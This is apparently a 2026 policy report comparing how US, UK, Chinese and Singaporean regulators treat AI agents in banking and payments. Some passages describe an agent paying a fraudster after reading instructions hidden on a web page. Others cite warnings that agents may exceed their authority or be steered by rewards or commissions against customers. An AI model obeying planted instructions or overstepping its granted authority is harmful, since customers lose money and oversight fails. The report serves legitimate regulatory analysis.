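The financial industry generally prefers flexible principles to detailed rules. In its response of 21 July (GFMA, 2026), the Global Financial Markets Association, which represents large banks and other capital-markets firms, welcomed the consultation and praised the FSB's leadership. The argument for flexibility is strongest where technology changes fastest. For example, a rule written in 2024 might have required a person to approve every output. That would have made sense for a system that drafted letters, but it would make most agents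 pointless. A uniform rule could also impose the same cost on a small insurer's document sorter as on a global bank's payment agent.

Some regulators also support flexibility. Michelle Bowman, the US Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, chairs the FSB committee to which the association addressed its response. In a July speech, she argued for lighter regulation of low-risk uses of AI and described working with regulators abroad to emphasise innovation, according to Campbell (2026), in *Bowman*. Excessive caution also carries risks, since a bank that avoids AI may miss fraud that a competitor would catch. Even Better Markets, a US non-profit that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, commended the FSB for recognising this risk.

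Better Markets' *Response to Consultation* also called the FSB's list of risks comprehensive, but only "at the level of the individual institution". The practices leave a gap because each is addressed to one firm, and a firm can manage its own dependence on a supplier without knowing how many competitors share it. A bank that followed all 12 practices could still take part in herding, when many firms make the same trade at once, and have no way to foresee it.

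Firmer rules would also make firms easier to compare. The practices set no maximum error rate, no amount above which a person must approve a payment and no minimum share of actions to review. One bank could require approval for payments above £1,000 and another only above £1 million, and both could say they had followed practice 10. The second bank may have good reasons, such as serving only large companies. But its supervisor would need detailed records to judge those reasons, and the FSB often qualifies its advice on records and controls with "where appropriate" or "may include".

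The case for binding rules is therefore stronger for records and basic controls than for numerical limits. A single approval limit for every bank would be arbitrary, and a fixed error rate could be out of date within a year. Separate identities for agents, a log of their transactions and a kill switch that the bank has tested would remain useful whatever model the agent ran on. They would also let a supervisor see whether a bank had used its freedom sensibly. Smaller firms would bear some extra cost, but a firm that cannot identify which of its agents moved a customer's money is not ready to let agents do so. The FSB cannot impose these minimum requirements, so national authorities would have to.

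## US bank guidance that leaves out generative AI and agents

The FSB lets national authorities decide whether to make any of its practices binding on banks. In the United States, that decision falls mainly to three agencies: the Federal Reserve; the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks; and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many state-chartered banks. On 17 April 2026, they replaced their guidance on banks' models and left generative AI and agents out of the new version.

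### How banks check a model

The old guidance dated from April 2011. The Federal Reserve called it SR 11-7, and the FDIC adopted it in 2017, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). The 2011 guidance set out a routine that suits statistical models, such as one that estimates how likely each borrower is to default.

The routine begins with sound model design. The staff who build the model write down its purpose, choose data and methods to fit, and record their reasons so that someone else can check them.

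Next, people who did not build the model validate it. They question its assumptions, look for gaps in the data and test it on loans that were not used to build it. Bank supervisors call this "effective challenge". The reviewers need enough expertise to find a fault, enough independence to report it and enough standing in the bank to get it fixed.

Once the model is in use, the bank compares its predictions with what actually happened. If the model gives each of 10,000 borrowers a 2% chance of defaulting within a year, the bank should expect about 200 defaults. If borrowers default independently, chance alone would rarely move the total by more than about 30. If 260 borrowers default, either the model is wrong or the economy has changed, and the bank needs to find out which.

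### What changed in April 2026

The Federal Reserve's new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2) still covers design, validation and monitoring, but more narrowly. It now defines a "model" as a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into quantitative estimates. Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) lists this narrower definition among the main changes. The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though it may also be relevant to smaller banks with many complex models.

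The agencies also state that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". SR 11-7 was not a statute either, but examiners tested banks against it, and Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) notes that banks and their suppliers relied on it heavily. Under a footnote to SR 26-2, the agencies can still act against violations of law and unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor model risk management. An examiner could no longer criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance on validation, but could still act if an unvalidated model had led the bank to make thousands of reckless loans.

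### What the exclusion covers

Another footnote describes generative and agentic AI models as "novel and rapidly evolving" and excludes them from the guidance for that reason. The principles still apply to traditional statistical models and to AI that is neither generative nor agentic, such as a machine-learning model that scores loan applicants.

The agencies define neither "generative" nor "agentic", so banks must decide which systems the guidance leaves out. If an agent collects an applicant's documents, runs the scoring model and sends out the decision, the guidance covers the scoring model but not the agent. The bank could validate the model thoroughly and still reject a good applicant because the agent left out a payslip. A language model that only sorts complaints into ten categories is a harder case, because it is generative by design but works as an ordinary classifier.

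The agencies' only advice on the excluded systems is one sentence saying that a bank's risk management and governance practices should guide its choice of controls. They specify no tests, records or limits. In its April bulletin, the OCC promised a request for information "in the near future" on model risk management and banks' use of AI, including generative AI and agents. More than seven months later, the agencies do not appear to have issued it.

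The OCC has since acted alone, issuing *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners, on 4 November. Citing an executive order, the agency now calls artificial intelligence "super intelligence", so the title does not refer to machines that outperform people. The OCC (2026) says the framework applies mainly to generative and agentic systems because the April guidance covers the rest. Its sixteen components include permitted uses, testing, suppliers and operational resilience.

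The OCC's framework suggests classifying a system by the consequences of failure, the authority the bank gives it and the degree of human oversight, however sophisticated the technology is. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft. But the framework creates no expectations for banks, and the OCC does not expect them to assess themselves against it, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026).

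### A customer-service agent in three steps

Banks' early uses of generative AI and agents have focused on productivity and customer service, according to an OCC report described in PYMNTS's *OCC Recommends Banks Sharpen AI Defense Tactics*. Suppose a bank runs a customer-service agent on an outside developer's model. The agent answers questions about fees, unfreezes cards, refunds charges of up to $50 and takes reports of payments customers do not recognise. SR 26-2 does not cover this agent, but the bank's validation team could still try to follow the old routine.

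**Design.** A list of boundaries is more useful than a written purpose for the agent, because customers will not keep to that purpose. One message might query a fee, mention a death in the family and ask whether to close a joint account. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that a bank may document what an agent is not designed to do, which data and systems it can access, and when a person must review its work. The team probably cannot inspect how the developer trained the model. SR 26-2 accepts that suppliers may withhold such details, and suggests comparison with other models where theory is hard to evaluate. The team could therefore run the same conversations through two developers' models and study where the responses differ.

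**Validation.** Suppose the agent gets through 2,000 test conversations without a serious error. As with the 100 failed attempts to copy a model's weights, this does not prove that the serious-error rate is zero. It could still be 0.15%, which would mean 75 serious errors in 50,000 conversations a day. Even this estimate assumes that the test conversations resemble real ones and that the agent does not change.

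The developer may change the model at any time, leaving the bank with test results for a model it no longer uses. The bank could negotiate advance notice and rerun its tests before accepting each update, but frequent updates would make this expensive. The agent may also answer the same question differently on different days, so the team has to repeat each test.

Tools change an agent's behaviour even if the model stays the same. An agent with ten tools can make five calls in 100,000 different sequences, and an eleventh tool raises the number to about 161,000. A team cannot test them all, so it may achieve more by limiting what each tool can do. Under the OCC's framework, model risk principles are instructive for such systems, but banks can adapt the scope, frequency and independence of their checks to unpredictable outputs and supplier updates.

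A bank can monitor a credit model by checking whether borrowers repay, but it often has no comparable outcome for checking an agent's answers to customers. Suppose a customer reports an unfamiliar $400 debit card payment. The agent replies that shops often trade under another name, and the customer leaves. The bank's system records the query as resolved, though the customer may have given up. The bank could find some of these failures by tracking repeat contacts and refunds that staff reverse, and by reviewing a sample of transcripts. A low complaint rate alone would be weak evidence that the agent was right.

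### Laws and guidance that still apply

The conversation about the $400 payment may also have started a legal deadline. Under Regulation E, the federal rule on electronic transfers, a customer can report an error to the bank orally or in writing. The bank generally has ten business days to investigate, or up to 45 days if it provisionally refunds the money. If the customer's message counts as a report, the bank could miss the deadline because the agent never passed the message on.

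These duties apply despite the exclusion from SR 26-2. A false statement about a fee can be a deceptive practice whether an employee or an agent made it. A lender that refuses credit must give the applicant specific reasons, even if an agent made the decision. Regulation E also requires banks to keep evidence of compliance for at least two years. For this agent, that evidence would sensibly include transcripts and a log of every tool it used.

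The April changes also left in place the agencies' 2023 guidance on third-party relationships, which covers a supplier relationship from planning and due diligence through the contract and monitoring to termination. Tyche Consulting notes that this guidance applies to AI a bank rents from a supplier. For the customer-service agent, it gives the bank a reason to negotiate for notice of updates, information about the developer's subcontractors and a way to switch to another model. It helps less with an agent that the bank's own staff built on a downloaded model.

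US brokers have more specific advice from FINRA, the industry-funded body that oversees them. Its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report*, published in December 2025, warns that an agent may act without human approval, exceed the authority its user intended or mishandle sensitive data. An agent's many steps can be hard to trace, a general-purpose agent may lack the knowledge a financial task requires, and a badly designed reward could lead an agent to harm investors.

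FINRA suggests that firms monitor what agents can access, decide where a person must approve their actions, record those actions and restrict what agents may do. The report creates no new duties, but FINRA's existing rules on supervision, communications and record-keeping apply whatever technology a broker uses. If the bank's brokerage arm used the same agent to answer questions about investment funds, it would have to supervise and keep the agent's messages to customers. Any orders an agent placed on an exchange would also be subject to US market-access controls.

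### Voluntary standards from NIST

Banks can voluntarily adopt the AI Risk Management Framework (2023) from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency. The framework has four functions. "Govern" covers assigning responsibilities, "map" covers establishing how people will use a system and whom it could affect, "measure" covers testing, and "manage" covers deciding which risks to reduce first. When mapping the customer-service agent, for example, a bank might find that many customers write in Spanish, so its validation team would know to test the agent in Spanish.

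NIST's 2024 profile for generative AI applies the agency's AI Risk Management Framework to twelve risks, including "confabulation" (confident false statements), and suggests more than 200 actions. The profile focuses more on what models produce than on what agents do, so it is better suited to a model that misstates a fee than to an agent that issues a wrong refund.

In January 2026 NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked for evidence on how to secure agents, including against instructions that attackers plant in material the agents read. In February it launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative to encourage common standards and protocols. In a separate concept paper, NIST asked how organisations should identify agents and control what those agents are authorised to do.

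Shared ways to identify agents would matter most when agents from different firms interact. The OCC's framework mentions outside agents that interact with a bank through its own channels. If a customer's personal agent asks the bank's agent to refund a charge, the bank needs to know which agent it is dealing with and whether the customer authorised the request. Neither the bank nor the personal agent's developer can set a shared method alone.

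In February 2026 the Treasury Department issued the first two of six planned resources: an AI lexicon and a version of the framework for finance, the *Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework* (Kuehner-Hebert, 2026, *New AI Risk Management Guides Can Help Community Banks*). The finance framework contains 230 control objectives, according to the *Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Roundup*. It is far more detailed than the one sentence in SR 26-2, although a small bank may struggle to apply it.

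### Prudent delay or a gap

Supporters of the exclusion say that agents are changing too quickly for a fixed framework. American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* takes this view, and adds that SR 26-2 recognises the risk of not using models as well as the risk of using bad ones. The customer-service agent example gives this view some support, because if the agencies had extended SR 11-7 to agents unchanged, the bank might have spent months validating a model that the developer replaced before it finished. Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, argues that examiners already have tools to make sure AI systems operate safely.

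Critics reply that banks are deploying agents in the meantime. According to American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, the agencies left bankers to sort out many concerns about AI for themselves. The article cites a 978% rise in US lawsuits related to generative AI between 2021 and 2025, but this is weak evidence because few people used generative AI in 2021 and the lawsuits were not only against banks.

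The better evidence for a gap is that examiners were asking about AI before banks knew what a good answer was. PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), citing Reuters, reported that examiners had begun to ask about AI in routine examinations by June. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reported in October that banking regulators were stepping up efforts to contain AI risks.

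State supervisors moved faster on examinations. In September their umbrella group published questions, document requests and risk tiers for examiners, according to Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026). State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks by number, but most of the largest banks have national charters and are supervised by the OCC. Pape's *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (2026) reports that attorneys general want Congress to take the opposite approach to the federal agencies.

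The exclusion may matter less than a separate change in August, when the OCC and FDIC made it harder for examiners to criticise banks so that they would concentrate on material financial risks rather than on process and documentation (Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks*). The agencies have a point, since an examiner occupied with paperwork may miss loans that could make the bank fail. But a bank's failure to control an agent usually shows first in its processes and documents, as a missing log or a test that nobody repeated after an update. By the time the losses are material, thousands of customers may have received wrong answers. In October the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee asked regulators to scrap the policies, warning that they could obstruct oversight of AI risks (Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*).

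Including agents in SR 26-2 would have given banks and examiners a common starting point, though it would not have forced banks to do much, because the guidance is not enforceable even for the models it covers. The agencies had good reason in April to avoid prescribing a validation method that might soon be obsolete. They have less excuse for delaying the request for information, since they could ask banks how they test agents without knowing the best method themselves. The OCC's framework narrows the gap only for banks the OCC supervises, so a national bank and a state-chartered competitor could run the same customer-service agent and face different questions about it.

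## UK expectations for agents that handle consumers' money

US bank supervisors left agents out of their new guidance, but Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat their customers, says its existing rules cover them. The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), a web page published on 24 November, sets out expectations for regulated firms, technology providers and social media platforms. The page is guidance and creates no new duties, but the rules it is based on are binding.

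### What the FCA asks of each group

According to *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026), the FCA is already talking to companies that want to offer personal AI agents to UK consumers. A personal agent works for the customer and may deal with many firms, unlike the savings agent, which a bank runs under its own name. The FCA is most concerned about agents that start transactions, move money, arrange borrowing or make investment decisions at speed and scale.

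Regulated firms must be able to show that they understand how much autonomy their systems have, what risks this creates and which controls would work in real time and under stress. They must also consider whether their own platforms and commercial partners could withstand disruption. These requirements are relevant to British banks, since The Star's *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025) found them ahead of European rivals in trying out agents for customer-facing tasks.

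Technology providers and social media platforms must work out what their agents do and whether any of it needs authorisation. The FCA also expects AI providers to state clearly the limits of the financial information their models generate, and to back these disclaimers with operational safeguards. The safeguards matter more because customers may not read a disclaimer after receiving a confident recommendation.

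Much fraud also begins on platforms. The FCA speech *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI* cites industry figures showing that Britain lost almost £1.3 billion to payment fraud in a year. Two-thirds of the cases in which fraudsters tricked customers into paying came through social media and messaging services.

Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) describes the FCA's separate guidance for consumers. Customers can approve each transaction or let an agent act within limits they set in advance, and they should find out what protection they have if something goes wrong. For firms, the FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) collects examples of good and poor practice from its supervision and testing schemes. O'Hanlon's *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* (30 November 2026) reports the FCA's view that agents need clear limits to protect consumers.

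### Where authorisation begins

UK financial regulation depends on what a company does, whatever technology it uses, according to *The Mills Review*, a study of AI in retail finance that the FCA's board commissioned. A company needs authorisation if it carries out a listed activity, involving a listed product, "by way of business", which means continuously and for commercial purposes (Mills, 2026). A company therefore can't avoid authorisation by calling itself a technology provider. The Treasury defines the boundary of regulation, and the FCA can only recommend changes.

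Suppose a technology company sells a personal agent, and a customer with £12,000 in savings asks it how to buy a £12,000 car.

The agent begins by explaining how car loans work and what they typically cost. Giving general information like this does not normally need authorisation. But if the agent connects to the customer's accounts at three banks and combines the balances, it is probably providing an account information service, which is regulated. If it urges the customer to apply for a particular lender's loan, the rules on financial promotions may apply too.

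Next, the agent looks at the customer's income and recommends putting the savings into a particular share fund and borrowing to buy the car. Mills describes regulated advice as a personal recommendation based on individual circumstances, so the company may now need authorisation as a financial adviser. Recommending an ordinary savings account would be different, because the rules on investment advice do not cover those accounts.

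An agent that compares lenders, fills in an application and submits it with the customer's agreement is probably credit broking. Lending Agent's *Regulatory overview*, the documentation for a demonstration product, treats an agent's conversation with a borrower as the same activity as a human broker's. The company might still be credit broking if it left the application form to the lender, because introducing a borrower to a lender can also count.

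Finally, the agent instructs the customer's bank to pay the dealer. Starting a payment from someone else's account is a payment service, and the company may need authorisation for that as well. Asking the customer to confirm the payment in the bank's app may not remove that need, because existing payment initiation services also rely on such confirmation.

A company may come to need authorisation without launching a new product. If its agent only explained loans at first and an update let it handle loan applications, the company could need authorisation from the day of the update. Stan (2026), in *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence*, reports that the FCA expects some products to need authorisation at launch and others to need it later as they develop. Offering regulated services without authorisation is a criminal offence in Britain, and the FCA has said it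 will use its powers against companies that do so.

The boundary is most disputed when the agent makes a recommendation. The FCA's published position has been that people who use general-purpose AI are not receiving regulated financial advice. In August, the lawyer Fatchett (2026) argued in *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?* that this conclusion deserves serious scrutiny. A customer who buys an unsuitable fund loses the same amount whether a chatbot or a licensed adviser recommended it, but only the adviser's client has a clear route to compensation. Mills found that about 26% of people trusted general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT for financial advice, and that few of them knew they would lack that protection.

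Regulated firms also complain of unfair competition. Under a new scheme called targeted support, they can make recommendations designed for groups of similar customers, while an unregulated chatbot can tailor its answer to one person. But regulating every chatbot that discusses money could leave many people without help, because only about 9% of consumers use traditional advice. Mills recommends a review of the regulatory boundary. In November the FCA acknowledged that the personal context a language model uses can make these legal questions harder.

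### Why buying an agent does not move the duties

If an authorised bank buys the same agent from the technology company and offers it to customers, the bank must follow the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. Firms must avoid causing foreseeable harm, sell products that meet customers' needs at fair value, give customers the information they need to decide, and support them afterwards.

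The car recommendation could easily breach that duty. If the loan costs 9% a year, the customer gains only if the share fund returns more than 9% after charges, and the fund may fall in value. The bank could foresee this harm with simple arithmetic, so it should have tested whether the agent recommends borrowing to invest, and blocked the recommendation for customers it does not suit.

Mills finds the Consumer Duty straightforward to apply when AI helps a customer decide, but harder when the customer has delegated the decision. A savings agent might make thousands of small choices after the customer consents once, and the customer may lose money before noticing. Firms told Mills that they wanted clearer advice on how to show good outcomes in such cases. A bank could send regular summaries and ask customers to renew their permission, but customers who renew without reading the summaries will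 understand little of what they are approving.

Under the Senior Managers Regime, firms assign responsibility for each area of the business to a named executive. The FCA can fine or ban an executive who failed to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in their area. If the savings agent locks away £30,000, the FCA can ask the executive in charge of savings what tests the bank ran and why the agent could transfer so much without approval.

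A firm that buys the agent from a supplier still has both duties, because they fall on whoever provides the regulated service. The contract might require the supplier to compensate the bank for the £30,000, but the bank would still have to put things right for the customer. According to Charltons Quantum, Nikhil Rathi, the FCA's chief executive, has told firms to strengthen their governance of outside suppliers.

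No firm that responded to Mills wanted to change this approach to accountability, although many were working out how to comply as they automated more. The approach gives one person inside the bank a strong reason to refuse a product that nobody can explain. But an executive has little control over a supplier's model, and it remains unsettled what counts as "reasonable steps" in that position. An executive who had negotiated notice of updates, repeated the tests and capped the agent's transfers would have a much better defence than one who had relied on the supplier's assurances.

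### When a customer's agent contacts a bank

Banks will also have to deal with agents they neither built nor bought. Suppose a bank receives a message, apparently from a customer's personal agent, requesting a transfer of £8,000 to a new account. The FCA expects firms to work out how they would know they were dealing with an agent, what the customer had consented to, what the agent was allowed to do and how the customer could get help.

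**Identity.** If an agent logs in with the customer's password, the bank can't tell it apart from the customer or a thief. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, Mills proposes giving each agent a distinct, verifiable identity linked to the person it acts for. The UK has not yet defined such an identity. Companies are setting their own standards for particular uses, and if these are incompatible, a bank may recognise one customer's agent but reject another's.

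**Consent and limits.** Payment rules assume that a person approves each payment. Mills expects agents to work instead under mandates, which customers grant in advance with set limits and can withdraw. A mandate might let an agent pay only energy and phone companies, up to £500 a month, until 31 March. The bank could then reject the £8,000 transfer automatically.

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google's Agent Payment Protocol already uses cryptographically signed mandates, and that more than 60 organisations, including Mastercard and PayPal, helped to develop it. A signature can prove what the customer permitted, but not that the agent used the permission well. The bank must also learn quickly when a customer withdraws a mandate, or a payment could still go out minutes later.

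Under the UK's payment regulations, the payment provider generally bears the loss from an unauthorised transaction. The law firm Pinsent Masons points out that a customer who gives an agent a budget of £100 a month has not authorised any individual payment. The firm considers it unclear whether the customer, the agent's developer, the payment provider or the merchant would be liable for a wrong payment.

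If the agent spends £140, it has exceeded its authority, and the payment provider could have checked the limit. If it spends £60 on running shoes that the customer dislikes, the customer may have to treat them as a bad purchase and return them. The hardest case is an agent that pays £90 to a fraudster because of instructions hidden on a web page. The payment is within the budget, the customer did nothing careless and the bank saw a valid mandate. The developer may have been best placed to prevent the loss, but the customer may have no practical way to recover the money from the developer.

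The FCA asks firms whether they should accept payments that an agent orders or makes from a digital wallet it controls. A bank that refused them all would limit its liability, but some customers would probably give their agents a password anyway. The bank would then process the same payments with less information about who made them.

### The regulators' joint statement

One purchase by a personal agent can involve several regulators. If the agent in the car example ranked lenders misleadingly and shared the customer's bank statements with all of them, the case could fall under competition and consumer law, data protection law and credit broking rules.

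On 30 October 2026, the four members of the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) published *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy*. The members are the FCA, the Competition and Markets Authority, the communications regulator Ofcom and the Information Commission, which enforces data protection law. Their joint statement explains how existing law applies to personal agents and how the regulators will work together as more people use them.

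An earlier paper from the forum makes clear that no UK regulator will accept "my agent did it" as a defence, according to Digital Watch's *The future of agentic AI*. The paper gives model providers a role in monitoring and emergency controls, while the organisations that deploy agents are expected to oversee them in use.

On 16 November the regulators wrote to ministers about the firms bringing these products to market (DRCF, 2026). They complained that "engagement has not been consistently early or open across the relevant regulators" (quoted in Loosemore, 2026, *Latest Agentic Score*). A company that asks only the FCA about credit broking could design its whole product before learning that it breaks data protection law. The FCA plans an "Agentic Policy Sprint" to bring firms, technology providers and policymakers together, but it had set no date when it announced the plan.

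### Whether buying agents serve their users

Authorisation and consent do not ensure that an agent chooses well. Bansal and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, tested agents' choices in a simulated market called Magentic Marketplace. Each customer had an assistant agent and each business had a service agent. The assistants did not know at first which businesses could meet a request or at what price, and the service agents did not know the customers' budgets.

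The agents could search, send and receive messages, propose orders and pay. In one example, an assistant looked for a restaurant that served empanadas and agua fresca (a fruit drink) and had free parking. The researchers invented all the customers, restaurants and building contractors in the experiment, which let them compare the agents' purchases with the best available ones.

The leading models came close to the best outcome for customers only when the search tool worked ideally, and results worsened sharply as the market grew. Every model also tended to accept the first proposal it received, which gave response speed a 10 to 30 times advantage over quality. If the faster of two equally good businesses made ten sales for each sale by the other, it would win about 91% of the customers. At 30 to one, the figure would be about 97%.

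The same habit could be expensive for the customer buying the car. If the first lender to reply offers £12,000 over three years at 9%, and a slower one offers the same loan at 7%, taking the first offer would cost about £400 more in interest. Businesses would also learn to spend money on faster replies instead of better loans.

A developer could make the agent wait until a deadline before comparing offers. This might not be enough, because the agents also did worse in larger markets, so it would be useful to add a simple program that calculates each loan's total cost.

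The experiment is limited evidence about finance, because choosing a restaurant is easier than choosing a loan and no customer could complain or switch to another agent. The models date from 2025 and newer ones are far more capable, so the figure of 10 to 30 times is not a reliable estimate for agents on sale now. Microsoft released the code, so banks and regulators can repeat the test with current models. The FCA could reasonably expect a firm to run a similar test before letting an agent shop for loans.

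An agent can also make poor choices for customers because those choices earn its developer more money. Mills warns that whoever controls the agent may influence which products customers see and how the agent ranks them, including through referral fees and paid placement. A more capable model would not solve this, and might make the bias harder to detect. A supervisor could ask the developer to run the same requests with and without commission data and see whether the recommendations change.

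Imperfect agents could still help many people. Mills estimates that £300 billion is held in low-interest accounts in Britain. A customer who moved £10,000 from an account paying 1% to one paying 4% would earn an extra £300 a year, even if a better agent would have found 4.2%. The benefit could shrink if most customers did the same. Mills suggests agents might move money continuously between providers, which could in theory change how banks price savings.

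### Whether existing rules are enough

In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee said the FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury were "not doing enough" about the risks of AI in finance. It criticised their "wait and see" approach and asked the FCA to issue practical guidance on consumer protection and senior managers' accountability by the end of the year. The Bank replied that it had already taken steps to assess the risks, and the FCA said it had worked to help firms use AI safely.

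By October, the FCA was folding six of the Mills Review's recommendations into existing work and planning to test how firms use AI, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026). With the examples of good practice and the November page, it has answered part of the committee's request. But the November page leaves firms to answer many questions themselves, including whether to accept an agent's payments at all.

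The Mills Review found the overall framework sound and said the FCA should not rush to write rules, so PYMNTS's *FCA Seeks More AI Regulation as Agents Take Over Finance* (2026) goes too far in presenting it as a call for tougher rules. Firms and other respondents wanted the current system clarified rather than changed, although regulated firms have an interest in avoiding new duties.

Rathi has since said that legislation cannot keep pace with AI. The law firm Burges Salmon summarises an FCA speech as making a similar point, that traditional rules are static and regulators may need to change structures that were not designed for agents. This is a good argument against writing technical controls into statute.

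The argument that rules soon become outdated is weaker for liability. When a fraudster hijacks an agent, who should bear the loss does not depend much on which model the agent runs, so a liability rule need not become outdated with the next release. The Consumer Duty can require a bank to avoid foreseeable harm, but it does not settle how a bank, a developer and a customer should share a loss that none of them intended. Without a clear rule, customers will not know how much protection they have until after they have lost money.

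## Rules written for agents in China, Singapore and Hong Kong

Authorities in China, Singapore and Hong Kong have published documents specifically about AI agents, whereas the FCA explains how existing rules apply to them. None of these documents sets fines, and Hong Kong's is only a discussion paper.

To compare the rules, suppose a bank with branches in Shanghai, Singapore and Hong Kong offers its business customers an agent that books staff travel and pays for it from the company's account. The bank bought the agent from a software firm, which built it on another developer's model.

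### China's guidelines

On 8 May 2026, three Chinese government bodies jointly issued guidelines on AI agents, according to Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026). The bodies were the Cyberspace Administration, which regulates the internet; the National Development and Reform Commission, which plans the economy; and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology.

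The guidelines are a policy document and set no start date or penalties. In the full translation in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, most sentences tell officials to study, explore or encourage something. The policy research firm Trivium China (2026) calls them "high-level opinions" that lay the groundwork for regulation. China's existing laws, including those on personal data and cyber security, still apply to the companies involved.

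The guidelines also promote agents, listing 19 areas of use from farming to court work. They implement the government's "AI+" programme, which aims for more than 70% adoption of agents and similar products by 2027, so the authorities that must restrain agents also have an adoption target to meet.

The guidelines define agents as systems "capable of autonomous perception, memory, decision-making, interaction, and execution". The travel agent meets this definition if it remembers travellers' preferences and buys tickets. A chatbot that only recommends flights probably does not, because it executes nothing.

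**Limits on authority.** The guidelines call for clear boundaries between decisions only the user may make, decisions that need the user's authorisation and decisions the agent may make alone. The travel agent might compare flights alone, buy a ticket only with authorisation and never raise its own spending limit. Users must keep the right to know what the agent decides and the final say over it. The guidelines do not assign particular actions to the three groups, so companies must do so until regulators give more detail.

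The Chinese guidelines mostly address the whole life of an agent, whereas the EU's AI Act gives developers and deployers separate lists of duties. The Chinese guidelines call for built-in rules that keep an agent's behaviour lawful, and for security checks on the models, software connections and extra tools it uses. They also warn against human-like designs that make children or elderly people emotionally dependent. Platforms and service providers should write user agreements that clearly define each side's rights and responsibilities. A voluntary rating scheme could mark down companies that hide defects or advertise falsely.

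In sensitive sectors and key industries, China's Cyberspace Administration and the relevant regulator will decide which uses to allow. They can apply measures such as registration, testing and product recalls. Lower-risk uses, such as entertainment and office work, will be subject mainly to self-assessment, reporting and the rules of the platforms that distribute agents.

The guidelines do not list the sensitive sectors. Geopolitechs expects finance, health care, government services and the courts to face stricter treatment. The travel agent could count as sensitive or not, because it does both office work (booking a hotel) and a financial service (moving money out of a bank account). Bill payment appears in the guidelines alongside shopping and office work, which suggests a lighter approach, but a banking regulator could still object to an agent with direct access to accounts.

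According to Geopolitechs, many Chinese experts think American fears about runaway agents are exaggerated, because people can limit an agent's computing power, credit and access. A credit limit would cap what the travel agent could lose. Access limits are less dependable, as the July intrusion at Hugging Face showed.

The guidelines also cover dealings between agents. They propose platforms where agents would register a digital identity and declare what they can do, and research into payments between agents. Two weeks later, China's standards authorities issued eight technical guidance documents on connecting agents, which appear in Han Kun Law Offices' list of new regulations, *新法规目录* (2026). With such standards, an airline's agent could check that the travel agent represents the company it names.

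### Singapore's voluntary framework

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which regulates and promotes the technology industry, launched its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI on 22 January 2026. Baker McKenzie (2026) calls it the world's first governance framework designed specifically for agents. The University of Hong Kong note *智能体规范应用与创新发展实施意见* (2026) contrasts Singapore's bottom-up approach with China's top-down one. China's government names the areas where it wants agents, while Singapore advises organisations on agents they have chosen themselves.

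Compliance with the framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Bird & Bird's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. The framework covers every organisation that deploys agents in Singapore, whether it built or bought them, so both the bank and its business customer could use it for the travel agent. It has four parts, which Human Resources Online's *New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI to guide Singapore organisations* describes as steps.

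Before using an agent, an organisation considers what could go wrong and then restricts the agent's powers. A bank might let its travel-booking agent search any airline's prices but pay only approved sellers, up to US$2,000 a booking. Under the principle of least privilege, the agent would have access to travellers' passport details, which it needs, but not their salaries.

**Human accountability.** The organisation must identify the critical points at which people have to answer for the agent. For travel, these might include the first payment to a new seller or a trip to a country under a safety warning. The framework also addresses automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's suggestions too readily, according to the blogger ypyl's summary, *Singapore Launches Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026).

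**Technical controls should apply throughout the agent's life.** Before launch, the bank could have the agent plan 500 past trips and compare its choices with what the travellers booked. Inside Privacy notes that Singapore's Cyber Security Agency published a discussion paper on securing agents a few months before the framework.

Organisations should help users act responsibly by telling them about the agent and training them to use it. Employees need to know what the agent can buy without approval and whom to call when it makes a mistake. But a badly designed agent could leave users to catch errors that the developer should have prevented, which would be unfair even to trained users.

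Financial firms may also have to meet their own supervisor's expectations. In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) proposed guidelines on AI risk management for all financial institutions, covering generative AI and agents as well as older systems. Firms would keep an inventory of their AI, assess the risk of each use and apply controls from development to retirement. The board and senior management would oversee this work.

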